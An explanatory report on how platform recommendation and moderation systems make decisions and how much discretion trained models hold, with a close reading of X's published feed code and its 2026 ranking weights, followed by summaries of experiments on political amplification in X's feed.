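# How much discretion deployed recommendation and moderation systems have

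## How feeds and moderation systems are built, and what discretion means

A recommender is the software that chooses and orders the posts or videos a user sees on a platform such as X, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. A moderation system looks for content that breaks the platform's rules or the law, and deletes it, limits its reach or leaves it alone. Both combine written rules, numbers staff choose, human reviewers and trained models, which are programs that learn from past examples to make predictions about new ones. Any of these may be the reason a post reaches few people rather than many.

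Platforms began to rank posts because users had too much to read. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it introduced ranking, its users were missing 70 percent of the posts in their feeds, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Moderators turned to software because they also have more posts than they can review.

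### From billions of posts to one page

Most large recommenders narrow down what to show in stages. When a user opens the app, the system first retrieves candidates, meaning posts or videos it might show. Meta (2023) described several retrieval sources for Explore, Instagram's page for discovering new accounts, each of which picks hundreds of items out of billions. Some sources follow a simple rule, such as collecting what is popular locally. Others use a pair of neural networks, one that turns a user's history into a list of numbers and one that does the same for each post. Training brings the two lists close together when the user is likely to engage with the post, so the system can fetch the posts whose numbers are nearest to the user's. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), who traced X's For You feed through its published code, report that it retrieves some 1,700 candidates, both from accounts the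 user follows and from others. Retrieval gets less public attention than ranking, but it eliminates nearly all posts, and no later step can bring them back.

The system next applies filters, which are rules that drop a candidate regardless of how it would have scored. X's code, for example, removes posts more than 48 hours old and posts the viewer has already seen. More filters can run after ranking.

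A ranking model then predicts how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each remaining candidate, such as clicking, liking, replying or asking to see fewer similar posts. It bases these predictions mostly on how similar users responded to similar posts. Explore ranks in two passes because its better, heavier model is too slow to run on every candidate. A light model first narrows thousands of candidates to the best 100, and the heavy model then scores those. The light model is trained to predict the heavy model's top picks, with no human judgment in between. Meta can retrain both models every hour as new data come in.

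The system combines the predictions into one score per candidate, and rules written by staff adjust the result. Explore may push down or drop a post that another model rates as potentially harmful, and a rule can stop the same author from appearing twice in a row. Finally, the system assembles the page, placing advertisements and suggested accounts among the ranked posts.

### The score and who sets it

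The usual formula is a weighted sum:

score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + … + (wₙ × pₙ)

Each p is the predicted probability that the user will take a particular action, such as liking the post, and each w is the ranking weight for that action. A weight can be negative, as in Explore's version, which lowers a post's score based on the probability that the user will ask to see less.

The model learns the probabilities in training. Engineers choose what information it receives and which actions it predicts, but nobody at the company writes down the chance that a particular person will like a particular post. People normally do set the weights. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, treat predicting reactions as a forecasting task and the weights as the platform's judgment of each reaction's value. They also point out that adding the weighted probabilities lets one reaction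 make up for another. If a reply carries ten times the weight of a like, a post can make up for a one-point lower percentage chance of a reply with a ten-point higher chance of a like. A post that provokes plenty of quick clicks can therefore outrank one that people stop to answer. X kept the additive form when it published a new version of its recommender in January 2026.

Staff do not always set each weight by hand. Explore has hundreds of adjustable numbers, and Meta describes tuning some of them with an automated search called Bayesian optimization. Staff choose which numbers to tune, which metric to raise and how far other metrics may fall. The software then sets the values, such as the weight given to a like, by testing combinations on live users, sometimes for more than a month.

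Narayanan goes further in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay and argues that engineers have very little control over the effects of their recommenders, because users and creators adapt to every change. That seems right, but engineers, not the model, still choose the weights, even when nobody foresees the consequences.

### How moderation works

A moderation case usually begins when a user reports an item, when the item matches material already known to break the rules, or when a classifier flags it. A classifier is a trained model that estimates whether an item belongs to a category such as hate speech.

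Matching relies on hashes, short digital fingerprints of files. TSPA's *Common Automation Models*, a primer from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, describes two sorts. With a cryptographic hash, changing a single pixel produces a different fingerprint, so the system catches only exact copies. A perceptual hash gives similar files similar fingerprints, which catches altered copies but can also produce false matches. In both cases, someone has already judged the original file, and the software applies that judgment to copies. It doesn't consider who posted a copy or why, though a terrorist group may post footage as propaganda and a human rights group may post the same footage as evidence of a war crime.

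A classifier has to handle posts that nobody has judged before. To build one, reviewers label a large sample of posts, for instance as abusive or not abusive, and the model learns to approximate their decisions. The company's definition of abuse can therefore shift slightly at two steps, when reviewers apply the written policy and when the model learns from their labels.

The classifier's output is only an estimate. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a separate system that uses this estimate to determine whether to delete the post, demote it (lower its reach without removing it) or send it to human reviewers. Such systems usually act when the classifier's score exceeds a set value, called a confidence threshold. When staff lower the threshold, the system catches more posts that break the rules but also deletes more that don't.

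Posts sent to human reviewers wait in a queue. Meta's *How review teams work* gives bullying as a typical case, because the same words can be a joke between friends or an attack. A user's report does not guarantee human review. Where software can analyze the post, Meta lets it settle the report automatically, which may mean taking no action. Users can appeal removals. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta commits to having people make the final decision on appeals against the loss of an account. It says users can still appeal decisions about a single post, but does not say who or what will decide those appeals.

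Demotion connects the two pipelines, since a moderation model's estimate can lower a post's place in the feed. Narayanan simulated demotion by cutting the chance that users would notice a post as it spread through a network. A 10 percent cut made almost no difference to the post's reach, while a 20 percent cut reduced it tenfold. The exact figures depend on the simulated network, but they show that a penalty's size is a poor guide to its effect.

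### What discretion means

Administrative lawyers have argued for decades about who decides when an official applies a rule, and most of them start from Kenneth Culp Davis's definition of discretion in *Discretionary Justice* (1969). Under that definition, a public officer has discretion when the "effective limits" on their power leave them "free to make a choice among possible courses of action or inaction". The word "effective" means that a rule nobody enforces does not count as a limit. Because the definition includes inaction, a police officer who lets a driver off uses discretion just as one who writes a ticket does, and so does a platform that leaves a post up.

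Kenneth Davis wanted to limit discretion rather than abolish it. The law professor Frank Remington explained in a review that year that Davis wanted to find the best point between strict rule and total freedom for each kind of decision, and then to ensure that any remaining freedom was "confined, structured, and checked".

Davis (2022), a different scholar of the same surname, objects in *Prosecutorial discretion in international criminal justice* to defining discretion as the space that rules leave open, which the philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared to the hole in a doughnut. Davis (2022) argues that if rules remove discretion because they steer the outcome, then habit, pressure and anything else that steers the outcome must remove it too, so it is arbitrary to single out rules. Davis (2022) instead defines discretion as the act of reaching a reasoned decision. By that definition an ordinary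 classifier has no discretion, which would leave little to ask. The older definition is more useful for machines, because it lets us ask what the rules left open without first settling whether the system that fills the gap can reason.

The objection still has force, because training examples also steer a model. Discretion here therefore means freedom to choose between outcomes that no rule or person has already fixed. Labeled examples influence a classifier's decisions, but they do not determine how it will classify a post unlike any of them.

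Government offices faced a version of this problem well before social media did. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers took over the work of two Dutch agencies. Officials who awarded student grants once had enormous discretion. One head of department refused money to a student he had seen arriving by car, and women could get less than men on the grounds that they could sew their own clothes. By the early 1980s the officials did little more than accept or reject the computer's proposals. After a new law in 1986 the computer decided, and a person looked at the file only if the student objected. Officials lost discretion over speeding fines too. A police officer could once let a driver go with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign was missing. After the reform of 1990 a camera read the license plate and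 a computer issued a fixed fine, which was no longer reduced for a missing sign.

Bovens and Zouridis concluded that discretion had moved to the systems' designers, who had to decide what vague legal terms would mean in software. In one case, a Dutch court rejected their translation of the rules on students' travel expenses. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that a computer decided 77 percent of Dutch child benefit claims in 2014 and about 90 percent of 11 million yearly tax returns. It also cites research that found discretion hidden rather than moved, because staff who enter information into a system can still influence the result.

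The comparison with platforms holds up to a point. The Dutch systems ran on if-then rules, and Bovens and Zouridis noted that laws of that form are much easier to automate than laws that merely list interests for an official to weigh. A ban on hate speech is closer to the second type. A programmer at the grants agency had to write down what counted as income, whereas a platform can hand its model a pile of labeled posts and never write the full definition at all. Some of the choosing then falls to neither the front-line reviewer nor the designer. Trained models may have discretion of their own in that gap, and how much they have differs by level:

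- **Discretion over the case** is the freedom to decide one item: whether this post stays up, or where it lands in this user's feed.
- **Discretion over the standard** is the freedom to decide what counts as spam or hate speech, or what makes one post more valuable than another.
- **Discretion over the goal** is the freedom to decide what the system is for, such as longer viewing or fewer complaints.

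A large volume of automatic decisions is, on its own, weak evidence that a system has discretion. The Dutch speeding computer, for example, handled nearly every case but had no discretion at any level.

### Three questions, tried on one post

To find out which part of a system decided an outcome, one can ask the following of each component:

1. Would the outcome have changed if this component's output had changed and everything else had stayed the same?
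2. Could anyone have stopped the decision before it took effect?
3. Does anyone correct it afterwards?

If the answer to the opening question is yes, a component was decisive, but it had discretion only if no person had fixed its output in advance.

Suppose a bus driver posts a video of herself reading out insults that passengers have shouted at her and asking them to stop. One of her followers opens the app 49 hours later, after a filter has dropped the video for being more than 48 hours old. A person set that limit, so the software had no choice about applying it, and no prediction by the ranking model could have changed the result.

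Another follower opens the app within the hour, and the video competes with a clip of a cat. Suppose staff have set the weights at 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −20 for a request to see less. The model gives the driver's video a 4 percent chance of a like, 1.2 percent of a reply and 0.2 percent of a "see less", so it scores 0.04 + 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.12. The cat clip's chances are 12, 0.3 and 0.1 percent, so it scores 0.13 and ranks first. The driver's video would have scored 0.14 and come first if the model had put its chance of a reply at 1.4 percent. It would also have come first, by 0.24 to 0.16, if staff had set the reply weight at 20. Staff chose that weight for every post on the platform, but nobody fixed the prediction for this video, so the model had discretion over the case while staff had it over the standard. Nobody checks the order before the page loads, and it is unlikely to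 be corrected later because the driver isn't told that her video came second and so has nothing to appeal against.

Now suppose a hate speech classifier picks up the insults and gives the video a score of 0.93. If the system deletes everything above 0.90, it removes the video without anyone having watched it. If the threshold were 0.95, the video would go to a reviewer, who would probably notice that the driver was quoting. The outcome depends on both the score and how sure staff decided the software must be before it acts alone. Here the driver can appeal. If she wins after three days, her video returns to her profile, but a 48-hour filter still keeps it out of the feed, so the correction does little to restore the audience she lost.

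### What the evidence can show

Published code shows which mechanisms exist and in what order they run. It often leaves out how strongly they act, because the company sets the important numbers elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer add that outsiders cannot confirm that the published code is the code in use. Studies that inspect source code are also rare. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which had inspected source code, and that audit did not concern a recommender.

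Company papers and engineering posts explain a system's design well but disclose few of its numerical values. Meta's account of Explore, for example, gives the scoring formula without the weights. Leaks can supply the missing numbers and the arguments staff had about them, but they show a system only as it was on one date. Court documents may contain internal messages and sworn testimony that a company would not have volunteered. The selection is slanted, though, because the parties choose what to file in order to win.

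Official data come mainly from the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to issue a statement of reasons for each moderation decision and file it in a public database. The database is the best source on how many decisions platforms make, but the platforms describe their own decisions. The act also lets approved researchers request internal data on risks to society.

Researchers can also study the system from outside. In a sock-puppet audit, they run automated accounts and record what the recommender shows them. This can show that a feed favors something but not why, and a scripted account only roughly approximates a person. Experiments on real users, such as switching some of them to a chronological feed, measure how ranking affects people, but they test the recommender as a whole. Li and Gao point out that neither audits nor field experiments can change a single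 component inside it, so they rebuilt X's recommender as a simulation. This let them change the scoring rule alone, but their results depend on how well the simulation matches the original.

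## X's For You feed: what the published code decides and what it leaves out

X users see the For You feed by default. X is the only major social network to have published parts of the software behind its feed, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Outsiders can therefore read filters and weights that they have to infer on other networks. The published code is in two public code repositories, each holding a different system, and commentary on "the X algorithm" easily confuses the two systems.

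### Two repositories, two systems

Twitter, as X was then called, made the first repository, twitter/the-algorithm, public in March 2023. The release lacked the trained models, their data and many settings, as Sol Messing pointed out that April in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from CSMaP, a research center at New York University. Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, was therefore too hopeful when he said that any interested person could now "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown" to users. Messing also corrected readers who had mistaken settings for Twitter's search engine for the ranking rules of the home feed.

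*How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, an online guide to the code, explains that the main repository sets every ranking weight to 0.0 by default and that the real values come from a companion repository for machine learning. Those values were 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply, and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with.

Musk promised to keep the public code up to date. Bekavac and Mayer count two substantive updates, in July 2023 and September 2025, so Social Media Today, a trade publication, is slightly too harsh when it writes that X never kept it up to date. The September 2025 update added 65,319 lines and brought in Grok, X's own language model, which can label posts before the system ranks them.

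The other repository, xai-org/x-algorithm, appeared in January 2026 and contains a rewritten recommender. Its central model, Phoenix, is a transformer (the type of neural network that chatbots run on) adapted from Grok. The 2025 code already included a version of Phoenix, but it was switched off by default, and an older model named Navi did the scoring. In January, X withheld the new weights "for security reasons", Engadget reported. In May, X added a small trained version of Phoenix that anyone can run.

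X's major release came on August 13, 2026. It included the weights, the filters for rule-breaking posts and the code X uses to train and run Phoenix, according to the Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"; Antipov, 2026). X has continued to revise this repository. Its Help Center still referred to the old one when Bekavac and Mayer chose what to audit, so a user who followed X's documentation would have read the code for the wrong system.

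### What an audit of the 2025 code could trace

In November 2026, Bekavac and Mayer published their audit of the September 2025 version of the old repository. That version has roughly 615,000 lines, too many to read in full, so they worked backwards from the finished timeline. They traced each decision to the component that produced it, then to whatever supplied that component, and checked that the feed actually uses the code. Each trace ended either inside the repository or at a dead-end, their term for a point where live code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X did not release.

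They sorted what they found into four tiers:

- **Fully inspectable:** X published both the logic and the numbers, as with the 48-hour age limit.
- **Parameter-dependent:** X published the logic but sets the numbers elsewhere. The discount for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow has a default of 0.75, for instance, which X can override.
- **Interface only:** the code calls an outside service or closed model, and a reader can see what comes back but not how the service arrived at it. The ranking model is in this tier.
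- **Opaque:** the code contains a name and nothing more. One example is a table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into retrieval on grounds that X has not published.

Scoring a single post can involve both published and unpublished parts of the system. Bekavac and Mayer traced a reply from a subscriber with a blue checkmark, scored for a viewer who doesn't follow the subscriber. About 35 sources can supply posts from unfollowed accounts, and unpublished settings determine which of them run. The code that applies the age limit and checks for duplicates and already seen posts is fully readable. Services that are not in the release then attach facts such as the author's checkmark, and Navi, which is also not in the release, predicts 15 kinds of engagement. The system adds up these predictions using weights that X sets elsewhere. It then multiplies the score by 0.75 because the viewer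 doesn't follow the author and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves 0.5625 of the original score. Readers can calculate this reduction from the published code, but not the original score.

The audit found 13 gaps in the published code that produces the feed. The most serious is probably the 30 ranking weights, which all default to zero. With those defaults, the formula would give every post the same score. Twenty-two of the weights can take any value from −10,000 to 10,000, so the code doesn't show whether X rewards or penalizes the actions they apply to. Other gaps include both ranking models, the instructions given to Grok, and the whole product behind a row of videos in the feed.

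The repository still contained 2023 code that the 2025 feed no longer runs. This code refers to 36 settings that X had since deleted, including the old ranker's 17 weights and some filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. Anyone who didn't check which code was live could have reported an abandoned filter as a secret part of the current feed.

In the March 2023 code, staff set the ranking advantage of the blue checkmark, which users can buy. The system multiplied a subscriber's scores by 4 for viewers who followed the author and by 2 for those who didn't. Those multipliers were gone by 2025, but the ranking model still received the checkmark as an input and could raise or lower a post because of it, by an amount learned in training. Staff chose to include the checkmark but no longer set its effect, so the later code has no multiplier for outsiders to dispute.

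### How many hand-written rules remain

X (2026) states in the new repository's introductory file (the README) that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system". PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported the same wording in January. A hand-engineered feature is information that engineers choose and calculate for a model, such as a reputation score for each author. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that somebody writes down.

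The claim about features is plausible if it refers to how Phoenix judges relevance, and further down the README X limits it to no manual feature engineering "for content relevance". The 2023 ranker took in several thousand features describing the user, the author and the post, as Li and Gao explain. Phoenix works from the sequence of posts that a viewer has liked, replied to or shared, and learns which patterns matter. Both rankers predict probabilities, but they use different evidence. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz, overstated the change when he told Engadget that the earlier version counted actual likes and replies while the new one estimates how likely they are.

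The part about heuristics is harder to accept. The same README lists ten filters that run before scoring and two that run afterwards. Among other things, they remove duplicates, old posts, posts the viewer has seen, posts from blocked authors and posts with muted words. Some of these filters carry out the user's own instructions, and it would be strange to want a model to reconsider them. Others, such as the age limit, are X's choices. Accounts of that limit differ. In January Engadget reported a one-day cutoff, and in August Antipov reported one of 48 hours, while *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a practitioner's walkthrough of the August code, found that the limit depends on where a post comes from.

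More rules run after the weighted sum. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* identifies five adjustments, in this order:

1. If a post's predicted negative reactions outweigh the positive ones, the system squeezes its score into a narrow band just above zero, below every other post.
2. One post by a little-known author can move up to about the 15th or 16th place. In August the author had to have fewer than 1,000 followers and the post fewer than 1,000 views.
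3. Each further post by the same author loses part of its score.
4. Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75 percent of their score. So do replies and reposts from accounts the viewer does follow.
5. A final step reshuffles roughly the top 150 posts so that similar ones do not crowd together, with a setting of 0.65 that balances score against variety.

The discount for repeated authors shows how little room such a rule leaves. A piece of pre-August code reproduced in skills.sh's *x algo scoring* already contained the formula, but with names in place of the numbers:

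multiplier = (1 − floor) × decayⁿ + floor

Here n is the number of posts by the same author that rank higher. The August release set the floor at 0.25 and the decay at 0.5. An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 percent, the third 43.75 and the fourth about 34, and this rule never cuts a post below 25 percent. The second post has to score 1.6 times as high as another author's first post to draw level with it. If the viewer doesn't follow the author, the 0.75 factor also applies, and the second post keeps about 47 percent. These multipliers are the same whatever Phoenix predicts. Even if it predicted that a viewer was almost certain to engage with eight posts in a row from one friend, the second would lose 37.5 percent of its score and each later one more than half.

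A separate set of rules determines whether X may show a post at all, and it is stricter for authors the viewer doesn't follow. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 checks that apply only to those authors. One relies on a spam classifier that X tunes to catch as much spam as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. X seems to assume that wrongly hiding a stranger's post does less harm than wrongly hiding one the viewer asked for. As a result, a post can look normal to an author's followers while reaching nobody new. The system picks 50 posts and displays 35, to allow for those these checks remove. X has also written at least one legal rule into the same code, a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections.

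Outsiders can't check X's claim that it removed "most" heuristics without a list of the ones it deleted. Those that remain are not minor, since the 0.75 factor alone applies to every post from an account the viewer doesn't follow. X's statement is fairly accurate about the inside of the ranking model, but it describes the feed as a whole poorly.

The model does have discretion earlier, when the system gathers the pool of posts. A component named Thunder adds recent posts from followed accounts by rule. For posts by strangers, Phoenix compares the viewer with millions of candidates and retrieves those it rates closest, without anyone at X specifying which strangers to include. SimClusters, an older method based on interest clusters, also retrieves strangers' posts.

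### The August weights

The table gives the main weights in the August 2026 release, as Antipov lists them.

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Following a link out of X | 0.2 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote or private message | 5 |
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
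| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

The weights multiply the probability that the viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. When the weights were published, people divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a comment to the code the next day to explain the mistake. On average, a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it would hardly affect the score without a large weight.

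As a hypothetical example, suppose Phoenix predicts that a viewer has a 2 percent chance of liking a post and a 0.002 percent chance of reporting it. The like adds 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 to the score, and the report subtracts 234 × 0.00002 = 0.0047, a little under half as much. If Phoenix predicts a 0.1 percent chance that another viewer will report the post, the report term subtracts 0.234, and the post probably won't appear in that viewer's feed. The penalty is small for most viewers and large for the few to whom Phoenix assigns a higher chance of reporting the post.

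A crowd therefore cannot bury a post through this formula simply by reporting it. According to X's comments, a negative reaction counts for ranking only if the person saw the post in the home feed, and it mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* rightly warns that mass reports could still influence moderation or the data on which X trains its models.

X's comment also complicates Li and Gao's description of the weights as the platform's judgment of what each reaction is worth, because part of each weight only corrects for how rare the action is. Muting an author counts almost twice as much against a post as blocking, which seems odd if the weights measure disapproval, but may just mean that the two happen at different rates. Without those rates, an outsider can't separate the platform's judgment from the correction for rarity.

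Even so, the weights can reverse the order of two posts while every prediction stays the same. Suppose post A is a pretty photograph, and Phoenix gives a viewer a 30 percent chance of liking it and a 0.5 percent chance of replying. Post B is a question about the local bus service, with a 5 percent chance of a like and a 2 percent chance of a reply. All other predictions are zero. With the 2023 reply weight of 13.5:

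A = 0.5 × 0.30 + 13.5 × 0.005 = 0.2175

B = 0.5 × 0.05 + 13.5 × 0.02 = 0.295

Post B comes first. With the August 2026 reply weight of 5:

A = 0.5 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.005 = 0.175

B = 0.5 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.125

Now post A comes first. The model's view of the viewer and of both posts is unchanged, so the people who lowered the reply weight changed the order. The switch happens at a weight of about 8.3. (Real posts would also have met a different model in 2026, with different predictions. The example isolates the weight.)

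As with the bus driver's video, a different prediction could also have reversed the order, but only for one post and one viewer. Changing the reply weight changes how questions rank against photographs in every feed on the platform.

The reply weight can also depend on the relationship between author and viewer. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a bonus for original posts when the author and viewer follow each other, which raises the reply weight from 5 to 20. With this bonus, post B would score 0.425, well above the photograph. Because the weight is multiplied by the predicted chance of a reply, a friend's post that the viewer is unlikely to answer gains almost nothing. Staff chose to give conversation between friends more reach, and Phoenix's predictions determine which friends' posts benefit.

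### What changed between August and December

X has continued to adjust the weights. The fullest account is *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (Mick, 2026), a thread in which Peter Mick reads each release with the help of the AI model Claude. According to Mick, the weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December. The August figure matches Antipov's and, after rounding, the one listed in Social Media Today. The later figures come only from Mick's reading, so they need checking against the repository's history before anyone relies on them.

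If they are right, the sizes of the steps suggest tuning by hand. The first two are exactly 10 percent each and the last is 5 percent. Only the step in early November, about 1.5 percent, is uneven. People tend to choose round percentages, while an automated search like the one Meta runs for Explore would more likely produce uneven ones. The four negative weights in the August table also fit this, since their sizes are the whole numbers 26, 36, 49 and 195 multiplied by 1.2, as though somebody had once raised the whole set by 20 percent. But this is an inference from arithmetic, and staff might also have tried a few round options on live users and kept whichever did best.

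Mick presents the December change as a heavier penalty, and it was heavier than the week before. Whether the penalty grew between August and December depends on which weight it is compared with. The weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708, so a given chance of "not interested" canceled a chance of a like 86.4 times as large in August but 78.7 times as large in December. Relative to a copied link, whose weight stayed at 20, the penalty grew by 29 percent.

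Other rules also changed. Mick reports that the push for new posts now covers authors with up to 50,000 followers, up from 1,000 in August, and only reaches viewers who read the post's language. Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow now appear in For You only if they are original. In December, the subscriber's reply that the 2025 code marked down to 0.5625 would not have appeared in that viewer's feed. The systems differ, so the comparison is loose, but in both cases people had decided how to treat such a reply before any model processed it.

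X's code gives some predictions a weight of zero, so improving them won't change the feed until someone at X changes the weight. The August code predicts whether a viewer will linger on a post but gives that prediction no weight, although each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004. By December, Mick writes, X had added a prediction of whether the viewer will finish a video, also with a weight of zero. Musk had said in October that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and completed reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

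### What the August release settled

The August release included the ranking weights, the largest gap in the 2025 code, though for the new system and not the one that Bekavac and Mayer audited. It also included the design of Phoenix and many of the switches that turn components on and off. *What's missing*, a set of anonymous notes on the release, lists what X held back: the trained parameters of the live Phoenix model, the prompts for the Grok-based labeling system, some rule files, the advertising auction and the code that assembles each user's history. X also hid several severity cutoffs by replacing them with 9.99. Under the audit's classification, the weights are now in the top tier, while the model's predictions and Grok's labels remain near the bottom.

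Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, argued for the release in a TechCrunch interview quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Coleman said people can now see the code that picks and ranks posts, along with the systems that filter out rule-breaking content, and can run some of it themselves. Coleman also invited outsiders to submit improvements, so that the algorithm would be made partly "by the public". X's engineers would consider the submissions, but X would still decide which to adopt. Social Media Today reports that Coleman also suggested users give a chatbot the source code and their own account data and ask what is holding their posts back.

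On the same day, X launched a tool for that purpose, a settings page named "Under the Hood". It lets users download a file showing whether X attached any labels to their account or posts in the past month that might limit their reach. X began with a random group of accounts at least a year old, and users must have posted at least ten times in the month. The tool helps those users, because people whose posts stop reaching strangers normally have no way to learn why. But the file contains only label totals, so a post that had no label and got a low score from Phoenix would not appear in it.

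John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget in February 2026 that X's published code was "redacted" and gave people the "pretense" of transparency, because nobody could use it for an audit or for oversight. The weights were still secret then. The August release partly addresses his criticism, because anyone can now calculate how a lower reply weight changes the scores of two posts, or how much an author's third post is marked down.

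Thickstun's other objection still holds. He argued that decisions are moving into neural networks, where even X's own engineers cannot follow them. Publishing the surrounding code does not make those decisions easier to follow. Coleman invites outsiders to run the ranker, but they have to use the small public model or train their own, and neither will make the same predictions as X's live model. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University told Engadget that he would want to see the training data, among other things, because a model trained on biased data may be biased whatever else X builds into it.

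It has long been unclear whether the public code is the code that X runs. Musk promised in July to open X's entire codebase after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to compare it with the live system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). The comparison would need to be thorough, because even a small omission can matter. In November, X added labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X's description, a post with the reply label gets no credit for predicted replies. By Mick's reading, the December code looks up these labels for the top 200 candidates each time it builds a feed. The repository does not include the final switch, which determines whether the labels affect the ranking, but Mick suspects that it is on.

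## Experiments on X's feed: what the ranking favours

The ranking weights X has published apply to actions, such as liking a post or replying to it, and not to a post's politics, tone or truth. But researchers have found that the feed favors some politics and moods over others. Their tests of live feeds took place between 2020 and 2024, before Phoenix, the ranking model X published in January 2026.

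A skew that nobody wrote into the rules can have several causes:

- **Supply:** one side may post more, or post things that more people like.
- **User behavior:** people choose whom to follow and what to react to.
- **Training data:** the model learns from past reactions and may overrate or underrate certain authors as a result.
- **Weights:** a high weight on replies helps whatever people argue about, even if staff never intended that.

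Staff can also boost an account by hand, and from outside the result may look the same as a skew caused by the weights or the training data. The cause matters because only the training data could give the model discretion that staff do not have. If the weights produce the skew, it results from a choice staff made, perhaps without knowing its effect.

### Politicians' reach in 2020

Twitter ran the largest experiment itself. When it introduced ranking in 2016, it left a random 1 percent of users on a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, nearly 2 million daily users, with a 4 percent sample of everyone else. The team, most of whom Twitter employed or paid, measured how many people in each group saw tweets from 3,634 accounts of legislators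 in seven countries between April 1 and August 15, 2020. An amplification of 0 percent means that tweets from a party's legislators reached the same share of both groups, and 100 percent means that they reached twice the share in the ranked group.

In six of the seven countries, ranking amplified the largest mainstream party of the right more than its rival on the left. In Germany, there was no significant difference. The difference was widest in Canada, where amplification was 43 percent for the Liberals and 167 percent for the Conservatives. In Britain, amplification was 112 percent for Labour and 176 percent for the Conservatives. Parties on the far left and far right generally gained less than moderate ones.

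However, Huszár and colleagues found no significant link between party and amplification when they looked at politicians individually. The two results are compatible because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two parties have two legislators each, and ranking doubles every legislator's audience from 100 people to 200. On the chronological feed no audiences overlap, so each party reaches 200 people. If ranking shows both of party A's legislators to the same 200 people, party A still reaches 200 and its amplification is zero. If it shows party B's legislators to 400 different people, party B's amplification is 100 percent, even though all four legislators' audiences grew equally.

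Twitter assigned users at random, so differences between the two groups' users cannot explain the gap. One party's habit of tweeting more cannot explain it either, since that would raise the party's reach on both feeds. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the weights from the effect of what the model had learned, and it tested a system whose weights Twitter had not published. The groups also influenced each other, because users with the chronological feed saw posts that users with the ranked feed had shared. Huszár and colleagues expect this to make their figures too low. Twitter had also used differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the experiment had partly shaped the 2020 feed it measured.

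### Angry posts in February 2023

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested the feed from February 11 to 27, 2023, weeks before Twitter first published its code, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each of 806 American users, the team used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that ranking would have shown, and also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

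These readers judged that 62 percent of the political tweets in the ranked feed expressed anger, against 52 percent in the chronological feed. Hostility toward a political group, either the reader's own or the other side, appeared in 44 percent of the ranked political tweets and 37 percent of the chronological ones. Readers also felt worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked tweets, though the study did not test whether the feeling lasted.

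Participants wanted the ranked political tweets slightly less than the chronological ones. Asked whether they wished to see more like them, on a scale from −1 for no to 1 for yes, they gave the ranked tweets an average of 0.47 and the chronological ones 0.52. Ranking is supposed to raise this score, and across tweets of all kinds it did so slightly.

Each participant rated both feeds, so their choice of whom to follow cannot by itself explain the extra anger. Milli and colleagues also re-sorted each person's roughly twenty tweets by what that person said they wanted. Anger and partisanship fell, which suggests that much of the skew came from the decision to rank by predicted engagement. Staff make that decision when they set the system's goal. The alternative ranking also had a drawback, since it reduced partisanship almost entirely by removing tweets from the other side, while hostility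 toward that side stayed about the same. It had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so the result is weak evidence of how a whole platform would look under that rule.

Left-leaning people outnumbered right-leaning people in the sample by about three to one. For left-leaning people, ranking doubled the share of political tweets that came from the right, from 8 to 16 percent. Right-leaning people saw 21 percent from the left with or without ranking. Ranking therefore did not simply surround people with those who agreed with them.

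### Switching users' feeds in summer 2023

The studies described so far measured what the feed showed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested whether the feed changed people's opinions. Between July and September 2023, they paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked or the chronological feed, which was assigned at random. X had no part in the experiment. Twitter had published its 2023 weights by the time the experiment took place.

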